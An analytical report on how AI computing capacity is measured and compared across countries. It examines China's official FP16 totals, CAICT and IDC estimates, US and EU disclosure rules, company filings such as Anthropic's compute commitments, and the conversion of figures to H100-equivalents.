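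CAICT's first index, the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), put China's total computing power at 135 EFLOPS for 2020. That figure left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as well as personal computers and phones. Coverage has changed little since then. The later blue book also excludes the three territories, citing a lack of data.

CAICT's world shares for 2023 are much more favourable to China than the outside estimates:

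| Type of compute, 2023 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 41% | 31% |
| Ordinary servers | 36% | 28% |
| AI servers | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputers | 54% | 20% |

For AI, this is an American lead of only 1.3 to 1, and CAICT says the United States overtook China that year. Epoch AI's estimates by location imply a lead of about 7 to 1 for chips added since 2022. Different dates explain part of the gap between the two ratios, since CAICT's six-year window starts in 2018 and ends before most of the recent American construction.

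The method probably favours China too. Export controls have forced Chinese buyers to accept weaker chips since late 2022, so the average Chinese AI server should be less powerful than the world average. CAICT gives the same formula for China and the world and doesn't publish the averages it used. If Chinese servers were 20% weaker than CAICT assumed, China's figure would fall from 289 to about 232 EFLOPS and its share from 33% to 28%.

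Spending data in the blue book also suggest that CAICT's share for China is too high. Buyers worldwide spent $47 billion on AI servers in 2023, while China's market for accelerated servers was worth $9.4 billion, or 20% of that. China is unlikely to have added a third of the performance with a fifth of the spending. The comparison is imperfect because the spending data cover one year, while CAICT's share covers six years.

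### IDC's estimates for China

IDC publishes its estimates with Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer. According to 谷, their report put China's AI compute at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1% from 2023, and forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. The 2024 estimate is eight times the ministry's 90 EFLOPS for the same date but 3% below the ministry's figure for March 2025, so it is best compared with the new official series.

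The official total for the end of 2025 was 53% higher than IDC had forecast, and by September 2026 the ministry's count had nearly reached the 2,782 EFLOPS that IDC expected for 2028. Either Chinese companies bought far more chips than IDC expected, or the official count includes compute that IDC's doesn't.

CAICT's and IDC's estimates are not independent. CAICT lists IDC among the suppliers of its shipment data, so an error in IDC's count would carry over into CAICT's totals. Inspur also has a commercial interest in the subject, since CAICT ranks it first in China's AI server market and credits it with 22% of the world market. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a newer IDC and Inspur report that attributes an "exponential surge" in demand to AI agents, a claim that favors Inspur's server business. The estimates may still be right, but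 these ties are a reason to check them against other evidence.

### What the totals leave out

**Chip types.** Neither agency publishes how many chips make up its total or which models they are. IDC counted 2.7 million cards sold in 2024, more than 820,000 of them Chinese. CAICT puts the Chinese share at 30%, up from 15% in 2023. These sales figures are only a partial guide to the national stock, which also contains chips from earlier years.

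China's official totals don't break compute down by company, so they don't show how much Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent owns. State telecoms operators disclose some of their own capacity. For example, China Mobile managed 37.6 EFLOPS of compute in mid-2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. That would be about 5% of the national figure for June 2025, if both are in FP16.

In June 2026, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, or at least 520,000 chips in total, but without the facilities' names or chip models, nobody can convert that count to EFLOPS. Some cities publish totals, and CAICT lists more than 33 EFLOPS for Beijing at the end of 2024, 100 for Shanghai in July 2025, and more than 62 for Shenzhen in March 2025. The Shenzhen figure includes capacity still under construction, so adding up the cities' figures would count chips that aren't running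 yet.

Neither agency publishes the minimum size a facility must be to count. CAICT's blue book uses the term "intelligent computing centre" for sites with at least 500 AI cards. If the national total used the same threshold, it would exclude the many smaller clusters in universities and companies.

**Training and inference.** The agencies don't report how China's compute is split between training and inference. CAICT has estimated that 357 of the world's 875 EFLOPS went to training in 2023, but applying that 41% to China would be a guess. Chinese developers may do more of their training abroad, where they can rent better chips.

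China's official compute totals probably include many idle chips, because an idle chip still counts as installed capacity. We don't know whether they also include smuggled chips, since a data centre operator could report its total EFLOPS without revealing where the chips came from, or could leave the illegal ones out. Adding an outside estimate of smuggling to the official total could therefore count some chips twice.

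### Full racks and idle chips

The ministry's utilisation rate of 71.4% is a poor measure of how many chips are idle. 闫 reports that Xinhua called it the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities in English. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a more exact term, the "rack utilization rate". This is the share of rack space that has equipment in it, so a data centre with full racks could report 100% even if all its chips were idle.

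The rate also covers ordinary data centres. CAICT put average rack occupancy at nearly 60% at the end of 2023. It has risen since then, evidently because more operators have filled their buildings, but this doesn't show that customers are using the AI chips inside.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT describes problems with use that the headline rate doesn't show. It writes that the load on AI computing centres varies widely, and singles out centres built by local governments or state-owned investment platforms. It also describes a tendency to value construction over operation, and urges governments to prevent a rush into redundant, low-quality projects. CAICT doesn't publish a national usage rate for AI chips, so the scale of the problem remains unclear. Some centres are busy, including one in Ningbo that reports using more than 80% of its compute.

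CAICT also found that large clusters rarely get close to their peak performance even when they are in use. Its industry survey suggests that a training run is doing well if it achieves 40–50% of the theoretical operations per second. This problem is separate from idleness, and American clusters have it too.

Officials now discuss these weaknesses openly. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said in September 2026 that the focus of policy had shifted from building facilities to whether businesses can find and use them, according to China Daily. The NDA's national platform could schedule work on 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains pace* (2026). That was about 7% of the national total, so the state still had no system for sending jobs to most of China's AI compute.

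### The Top500 and LineShine

China used to give outsiders much better information about its largest supercomputers. Its Sunway TaihuLight ranked first in the Top500 for two years from 2016. Chinese centres later stopped submitting their fastest machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway system that had not been submitted. By then the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A public ranking would have drawn attention to any foreign parts the centres still depended on.

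The missing entries also affect Chinese statistics. CAICT relies partly on the Top500 for its supercomputer estimates, so the 20% world share it gives China for 2023 may be too low.

In June 2026 a Chinese centre made a result public after a period of silence. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, one of the centres on the Entity List. In a run intended for the Top500, LineShine reached 2.198 EFLOPS on the ranking's 64-bit test, ahead of the 1.809 EFLOPS of El Capitan in California. Going by The Star's ratio of 6,000 to 1, all the Chinese machines then on the list together reached only about 0.3 EFLOPS. Adding LineShine raises China's publicly tested total about eightfold.

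LineShine has very little effect on China's AI compute figures. Its theoretical peak at FP16 is 11 EFLOPS, about 0.5% of the ministry's total for the same month. Unusually, it has arithmetic units for AI built into its main processors instead of using separate AI chips. Under CAICT's method it would count as a supercomputer and add nothing to the AI category.

The disclosure was also selective. Dongarra lists the number of nodes, the memory, the network speed and a power draw of about 42 megawatts, far more detail than anyone has published about a typical Chinese AI cluster. The processor is Chinese, but the disclosure omits its manufacturer and the process used to make it, which an American official would need to know to target the supply chain.

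### What company prospectuses add

Stock market listings are making some parts of the industry more visible. A company that wants to sell shares has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and in Shanghai it must also disclose sales volumes, price trends and its largest customers. Applicants can mask details they consider trade secrets. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax followed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

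If a chip designer reports how many chips of each model it has sold, multiplying each count by that chip's rated speed and adding the results gives the company's contribution to the national stock. A model developer's spending on computing services gives a rough idea of how much capacity it rents but may not show where the chips are.

Prospectuses don't cover the largest suppliers and buyers. Huawei, which Epoch AI ranks as the leading source of AI compute in China, has never listed its shares, and neither has ByteDance. Analysts can therefore use prospectuses to check a few small entries in an estimate of China's AI compute, but not to supply the main ones.

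### Reasons to overstate and to withhold

Chinese officials have reasons to report high totals. The central government sets numerical targets for compute, and CAICT ranks the provinces by an index in which computing capacity is one of five components. A local official can raise the province's capacity by building a centre that few customers want. The underused local centres that CAICT describes fit this incentive. However, they are evidence of wasteful building rather than false reporting, since they still contain real chips.

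Evidence of false reporting is weaker. The change to FP16 made the headline number far larger, but FP16 is also the more suitable precision for AI, and the ministry calculated its later growth rates correctly within the new series. The doubling in late 2025 and the growing unmonitored share in the NDA's total are as consistent with agencies finding facilities they had overlooked as with exaggeration.

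The case for deliberate withholding is stronger, because the government has much of the missing information. The NDA's platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities by the end of 2025, according to Global Times, so site-level records exist for a large part of the total. A list of sites, owners and chip models would show American officials which companies hold restricted chips and how quickly Chinese replacements are arriving. Avoiding that disclosure could also be why LineShine's chipmaker is unnamed. Commercial secrecy could explain some of the missing information too, since American cloud companies don't publish full inventories of their chips either.

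## What the United States and other countries publish

The United States has no official total for AI compute because no agency collects the necessary data. Private companies own most of the chips, and no federal law requires them to tell a statistical agency how many they have. The public learns about American compute through other disclosure rules, which include laws, statistical practices and customs. Most of these rules serve investors or electricity planners, so the figures are usually in dollars or megawatts.

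The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US agency for energy statistics, acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centres use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA has proposed a yearly survey starting in 2027, but it would cover energy rather than chips, and the agency would publish only aggregate results.

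For now, federal researchers rely on a model to estimate data centres' electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the equipment that data centres are expected to buy and estimates how much electricity each device will use. It projects that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Because this estimate is based on equipment shipments, it is not an independent check on a chip count that is also based on shipments.

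### The reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to collecting the data needed to compare national AI compute. In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, proposed detailed rules a year later in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

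The proposed rule applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, or 100 EFLOPS, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. BIS excluded sparsity and, like chipmakers, counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it didn't specify a precision, and 100 EFLOPS is about 101,000 H100s at dense FP16 or 50,500 at dense FP8. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest FP8, but a company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster could have used FP16 to argue that it was below the threshold.

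Either way, the threshold was high for its time. The cluster that trained GPT-4 had roughly 7.5 EFLOPS, about a thirteenth of the threshold. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Coverage would probably have improved as clusters grew. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's data averaged about 190,000 H100e each in late 2025, so many would qualify today if each were a single cluster.

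The rule would still not have produced a public total. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter and then answered its questions within 30 days, and BIS would have kept the answers confidential. The proposed list of question topics covered training, model weights and safety tests. The list was open-ended, but it didn't mention a cluster's location or computing power, which the executive order required companies to report.

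The rule also defined its scope by a company's nationality rather than a cluster's location. It covered entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, so an American company would have had to report its large clusters in Malaysia. The reported total would have been close to a count by ownership. BIS could have derived a partial count by location from it only if it had asked where each cluster was.

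BIS presented the reports mainly as a way to check that AI systems were safe, reliable and secure against cyberattacks and foreign misuse, not as a source of statistics.

There is no such federal duty today. The rule's entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the order as "now-repealed". BIS carried out one mandatory survey of model developers in January 2024, before it proposed the rule, so the government may hold some confidential data from that year, but it would be far out of date.

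### Spending commitments are not chips

Securities law fills part of the gap by requiring a company to disclose its large financial obligations in any prospectus it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and its filings contain some of the most detailed figures available for any AI developer.

The amended prospectus of 2 November put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) also gives the timing of the payments, from which a yearly average follows:

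| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Only 8% of the money is due in the first year, and about half is for 2031 or later. Much of the total therefore pays for capacity that doesn't exist yet, and some may pay for chips that nobody has designed, so the total isn't comparable to China's installed capacity.

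The same company's total can also vary greatly depending on what it includes. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) put future spending at $542–567 billion a week before the $895.4 billion figure appeared. Her sum probably omitted some of the leases, because the October prospectus had left the combined total of purchases and leases blank. The $895.4 billion figure leaves out another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

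Even a precise dollar figure for a single year wouldn't show how many chips it paid for, because prices vary. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour on a long contract and $3 on a short one. A billion dollars would then rent about 57,000 H100s for a year on long contracts, or about 38,000 on short ones.

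A total in dollars also doesn't show the mix of chips it pays for, and chips differ in price and speed. Forlini lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and both Nvidia and AMD GPUs among the chips Anthropic uses. Part of the money goes to things other than chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that some of the company's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Some agreements may also require Anthropic to pay for capacity it never uses.

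### One cluster in several companies' accounts

Financial filings also record ownership and contracts rather than physical machines. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. Most of its capacity is, or will be, on other companies' balance sheets.

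Adding up several companies' filings can count the same chips more than once. When a cloud company buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in the cloud company's capital spending, the rent in Anthropic's commitments, and the sale in the manufacturer's revenue.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a separate financing entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. The details are spread across four other companies' filings. Other deals are easy to miss, such as a reported $6.8 billion contract with CoreWeave that appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

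These filings are safest to use for following one company over time by one measure. Forlini reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A later figure on the same basis would show whether its spending had grown, although this could understate the growth in compute if prices fell. Each figure also needs an exact date, because Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart.

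### Gigawatts are not chips either

Companies often describe new AI capacity by the electricity it will need. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic's announcement, reproduced by the Singaporean investor GIC, lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. *Meet the father of Claude*, investor research from InterCapital, gives about 3.5 gigawatts for the Google and Broadcom deal. These two figures may describe different stages of the agreement, but neither includes chips already running.

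InterCapital's table of Anthropic's contracts shows how hard it is to get from one unit to another:

| Supplier | Term | Commitment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ten years from 2026 | over $100 billion | up to 5 GW |
| SpaceX | through May 2029 | up to $45 billion | not given |
| Google and Broadcom | 2027–2031 | undisclosed | about 3.5 GW |

The blanks can't be filled reliably by proportion, because the Amazon contract lasts ten years and the SpaceX contract about three, so each dollar buys a different length of use. At the Amazon row's rate of about $20 billion per gigawatt, the SpaceX deal would be worth 2.25 gigawatts. Forlini's later figure for the SpaceX deals, up to $120.5 billion through 2029, would imply six gigawatts at the same rate, but that estimate would be no more reliable.

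A company's power figure may cover the whole site, including cooling, or only the computing equipment. The number of chips that power can support also depends on how much each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. A gigawatt supports about 670,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each and 500,000 at 2 kilowatts, though the 500,000 may well be newer chips that do more operations per second in total.

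Announced sites can at least help locate future capacity. In a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf, capefearadvisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The record gives the place, size and dates, so someone can later check whether the building opened.

No public system does this checking for the whole country. The US Department of Energy argued in October 2026 that continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" would help assign the costs of new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had proposed a registry of data centres in July (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities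 to report customers of 50 megawatts or more (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Such a registry could show where large loads are, but not which chips they power.

### What the state laws ask for

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The laws concern how developers manage risk, and none requires a developer to publish how many chips it has.

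California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers.

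New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might see records of a company's compute, but the audits are about safety and are unlikely to produce a public capacity figure.

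California's threshold looks like a measure of capacity, but it is a total number of operations rather than a speed. Suppose a developer's H100s achieve 40% of their dense FP16 peak during training. With *N* chips, the time needed to reach the threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (*N* × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 292 days to reach the threshold, and a cluster of 100,000 chips about 29 days. The fact that a model crossed the threshold is therefore very weak evidence of the size of the cluster that trained it.

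California's SB 53 is most likely to produce capacity data through its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The law calls for a report on CalCompute that would include a survey of the state's public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure. That work depends on funding from the legislature, and the law doesn't require a count of AI chips.

### Energy reporting in the European Union

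The European Union has a much broader reporting duty for data centres than the United States. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 require operators to report every year on each data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That much power would supply only a few hundred AI chips, so the duty should cover almost any site with a large AI cluster. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

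Operators report each site's location, floor area, installed power, energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy, as well as the capacity of its servers and storage. The server figure is poorly suited to comparing national AI compute because it relies on a performance test for ordinary servers. It doesn't measure the peak operations per second of AI chips, and nobody can convert it to EFLOPS or H100e.

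Much of this information is not public. The European Commission publishes totals for each member state and for the EU as a whole, but keeps data from individual data centres confidential. The directive also requires member states to make operators publish some basic information, except for trade secrets. An outsider may therefore be able to find a site's energy use but not whether it houses AI chips.

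The national totals can still set an upper limit on the number of AI chips a country is running. If its data centres have 600 megawatts of installed computing equipment, and each AI chip needs at least 1.2 kilowatts including its share of the server's power, the country can't be running more than 500,000 such chips. The true number is probably far lower, because most of that equipment serves other purposes. The limit is reliable only if the total also includes sites that are below the reporting threshold, exempt from reporting, or run by operators that failed to report.

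The EU's AI Act requires information about training by model, not by location. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the number of operations used in training and how long training took. They must give it on request to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. A developer must also notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 training operations, the level at which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

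An official who knew how many operations a training run used and how long it took could roughly estimate the size of the cluster. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, the average rate was about 5.8 EFLOPS. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, the cluster's peak was about 14.5 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 14,600 H100s at dense FP16.

The public usually can't repeat the calculation, because developers don't have to publish these documents. The result also wouldn't measure European capacity, because the AI Act covers any such model sold in the EU, even one trained on a cluster in Texas.

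### Public programmes in other countries

Governments report their public compute programmes in different units. The table lists official or officially backed figures for six countries. Most date from 2025, and several of the programmes have probably grown since.

| Country and programme | Figure | Precision | Installed or planned | Public or private | Date | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
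| UK, Isambard-AI | 21 EFLOPS (5,448 chips) | not in headline figure | installed | public | July 2025 | government funding |
| UK, AI Research Resource | 420 EFLOPS | not in headline figure | planned for 2030 | public | July 2025 | policy paper |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6.22 EFLOPS (6,128 chips) | FP16 | installed | public | January 2025 | government funding |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | over 38,000 chips | none | offered through the scheme | private, with public subsidy | late 2025 | cabinet decision, March 2024 |
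| South Korea, Nvidia partnership | over 260,000 chips | none | planned | up to 50,000 public, the rest private | October 2025 | government and company agreements |
| Canada, Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | up to C$2 billion | none | planned | both | December 2024 | 2024 federal budget |
| UAE, Abu Dhabi AI campus | 5 GW | none | planned | state-backed and private companies | May 2025 | agreement with the United States |

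None of these figures is a national total. Canada's figure is a sum of money divided among public supercomputers, support for private data centres and help for companies that need to rent compute. The Emirati figure is the planned power capacity of a whole campus, and American companies expect to operate much of that capacity. Converting either figure to a chip count requires further assumptions.

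Britain's Isambard-AI and Japan's ABCI 3.0 can be compared by their chip counts, but not by their headline figures. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s and ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, and the GPUs in both have the same rated speed as an H100. Yet the headline figures are 21 EFLOPS for Isambard-AI and 6.22 for ABCI 3.0, which would make Isambard-AI more than three times as powerful.

Multiplying Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs by the H100's FP8 speed with sparsity, 3,958 TFLOPS, gives 21.6 EFLOPS, so the British figure almost certainly assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity. At dense FP16, Isambard-AI's GPUs come to about 5.4 EFLOPS and ABCI 3.0's to about 6.1, which makes the Japanese machine about 12% larger. The two can be compared because both are installed and public, their dates are close, and their chips are similar enough to measure on the same basis.

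The same correction probably applies to Britain's 2030 plan. The government describes 420 EFLOPS as a twentyfold expansion, which suggests that it uses the same basis as the 21 EFLOPS for Isambard-AI. If so, the planned capacity would be about 105 EFLOPS at dense FP16, and comparing the 420 figure with China's official series, which uses FP16, would overstate the British programme about fourfold.

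The Indian and South Korean figures are both chip counts, but they cover different things, so the ratio of almost 7 to 1 between them is not a reliable comparison of the two countries' compute. India's 38,000 are chips that approved companies offer to users through a subsidised scheme. They include several kinds of chip with very different speeds, and exclude chips that Indian companies own outside the scheme. South Korea's 260,000 are future deliveries, including chips for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

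Counting only the South Korean government's share reduces the ratio to about 1.3 to 1, but this still compares planned chips with available ones. To compare the programmes directly, an analyst would need the number and models of chips that each government's programme had running on the same date.

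## Converting the figures to one unit

National totals need the same correction as the British and Japanese supercomputers. Before dividing one figure by another, an analyst has to put both on the same basis, and the most practical basis for AI compute is the H100-equivalent. The conversion has four steps:

1. Find the precision. The original announcement often carries a label such as FP16 that news reports drop.
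2. Find out whether the figure assumes sparsity, which doubles most of Nvidia's ratings. If the source gives a number of chips, divide the total by it and compare the result with the chip's datasheet.
3. Divide by the H100's peak at the same precision, dense or sparse to match the figure.
4. Record what is still uncertain, as a range where possible.

The H100's peaks, from Nvidia and from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical reference page last checked in February 2026, give the following factors:

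| Label on the figure | H100 peak | 1 EFLOPS equals |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 TFLOPS | about 14,900 H100e |
| FP16, dense | 989 TFLOPS | about 1,010 H100e |
| FP16, sparse | 1,979 TFLOPS | about 505 H100e |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 TFLOPS | about 505 H100e |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 TFLOPS | about 253 H100e |

Chip speeds have to be compared at the same precision because some chips speed up much more than others when the precision falls. The LX2 processor in China's LineShine supercomputer does 60.3 TFLOPS at FP64, 90% of an H100's speed, but at FP16 it does 241.2 TFLOPS, only 24% of an H100's speed. Dividing the LX2's FP16 speed by the H100's FP64 speed would count each LX2 as 3.6 H100s.

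Totals in FP32 are best left unconverted. The H100's ordinary FP32 speed is 67 TFLOPS, so the 90 EFLOPS that China's industry ministry reported for the end of 2024, apparently in FP32, would convert to 1.3 million H100e. The 748 EFLOPS it reported three months later, apparently in FP16, convert to about 760,000. The conversion causes this apparent drop of almost half. The H100 is unusually slow at FP32 compared with FP16, so dividing an FP32 total by the H100's FP32 speed inflates the count for chips with a smaller gap between the two.

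Chinese officials measure compute in FP16 operations, while Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) and ChinaTalk define H100e by peak 8-bit operations. The choice of precision doesn't change the H100e figure for most chips, because they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at FP16, just as the H100 does. Google's TPU v3, an older chip, is an exception because it does 123 trillion operations per second at either precision. It counts as 0.062 H100e in the data from You and colleagues, but would count as 0.124 at FP16.

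There are also two kinds of 8-bit arithmetic. The A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B can multiply 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) but not 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) rates each cluster by its highest non-sparse "FLOP/s" at 32, 16 or 8 bits. An analyst who read "FLOP/s" literally would exclude INT8, compare an A100's 312 TFLOPS with an H100's 1,979, and get 0.16 H100e, half the usual value.

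### China's official totals in H100e

Some reports of the Chinese totals omit the precision, but others supply it. 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, labels the figure for the end of 2025 as FP16, and 新华社's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) does the same for June 2026. If all three totals below are dense, the conversion is simple:

| Date | Official total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
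| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |

Mistaking the June figure for FP64 gives about 33 million H100e. That error is easy to catch, since the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025. Mistaking it for dense 8-bit compute gives 1.1 million, which halves China's compute but looks plausible.

Sparsity causes an error of the same size, and neither official label excludes sparse ratings. At least one Chinese institution mixes sparse and dense ratings. IHEP's *计算系统*, a page about the AI cluster at China's Institute of High Energy Physics, lists Nvidia's A800 at 625 TFLOPS of FP16, a sparse rating. It lists the K100AI, a chip from the Chinese designer Hygon, at 196 TFLOPS, which is apparently dense. A server with eight A800s therefore looks 3.2 times as fast as one with eight K100AIs, but the ratio is about 1.6 when dense ratings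 are used for both. The listed figures for the institute's six servers add up to 14.2 PFLOPS, while the dense total is about 10.2.

If operators across the country report their chips this way, part of the national total is sparse, but probably not all of it. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese-designed chips provide about half of the compute inside China. If all of those chips have dense ratings and all the foreign chips have sparse ones, the 2,185 EFLOPS would consist of about 730 from Chinese chips and 1,460 from foreign chips. Converting the foreign part to a dense basis would halve it to 730, making the corrected total about 1,460 EFLOPS, or 1.5 million H100e.

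A careful record of the June figure would therefore include the estimate of 2.2 million H100e, its source (an official FP16 total), the assumption that the ratings are dense, and the possibility that the figure is as low as 1.5 million.

### The same number of chips, very different compute

Governments and companies often give a number of chips and nothing else. The table shows what 100,000 chips amount to, using the conversion factors in ChinaTalk's estimates:

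| 100,000 of these chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 15,000 |
| Hygon (average of chips sold) | 17,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 34,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 77,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 250,000 |

The B200s have almost 17 times the compute of the H20s. A company with 20,000 B200s has more compute than one with 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, although a ranking by number of chips would put it far behind.

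Knowing a chip's model isn't always enough to convert a chip count to H100e. The published FP16 speeds that You and colleagues found for versions of the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, so 100,000 of them could be 28,000 to 40,000 H100e. Huawei hasn't published an INT8 speed for the 910C, so the researchers assume it is about twice the FP16 speed. They estimate that all the Ascends sold in 2025 amount to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 that also covers uncertainty about the number of chips.

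The count of China's largest clusters has the same weakness. 高 reports 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, and the official count had reached 52 by June 2026. If both counts use the same definition, the ten additional clusters contain at least 100,000 chips. Based on the table, 100,000 chips could equal anywhere from 15,000 to 250,000 H100e.

### The "100,000-card" cluster

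In July 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon announced the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI cards. 毛 and 梁 (2026) report in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* that the cluster is in use and that its chips, storage and network are all Chinese-designed. 陈 (2026) reports in *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* that it uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese designers and supports every precision from FP64 to INT8. Neither report gives a total in FLOPS.

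If the cards are like the Hygon chips in ChinaTalk's data, the whole cluster has about 17,000 H100e. If they match the K100AI, it has 19.6 EFLOPS, or about 20,000 H100e. Either way, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be five or six times as powerful, and the Sugon 8000 would make up less than 1% of China's official total for June.

Sugon may be using a newer and faster card. If its cards were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster would have about 77,000 H100e. That is probably too high, because FP64 circuits take up space that a pure AI chip can use for low-precision arithmetic. The public information does not support a range narrower than 17,000 to 77,000 H100e.

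Even the number of cards is less certain than the name suggests. When Sugon exhibited the hardware in October, Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, described it as "capable of supporting" over 100,000 cards, which could refer to the size the design allows rather than the number installed. 陈 reports that more than 70 applications have run at a scale of 10,000 cards, a tenth of the machine.

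### The "6,000 times" claim

The Star's headline divides the ministry's March 2026 total by the Chinese results in the Top500 ranking, two numbers with almost nothing in common:

| | Ministry total | Chinese machines in the Top500 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP16 | FP64 |
| Coverage | AI computing facilities across the country | the few supercomputers whose owners submitted results |
| Performance | capacity, probably rated peak | measured speed on one test |
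| Date | March 2026 | November 2025 |

The ratio also depends on which machines China chooses to submit. LineShine's result alone would have cut it from 6,000 to about 750.

The headline compares the official total with "current estimates" taken from the Top500, which does not estimate national AI compute. ChinaTalk does estimate it, and its figures for chips inside China (legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese designs) add up to about 1.8 million H100e, close to the ministry's March total of 1.9 million. The match may be partly luck, because the smuggling figure is so uncertain, but it rules out a hidden stock thousands of times larger than outsiders had thought.

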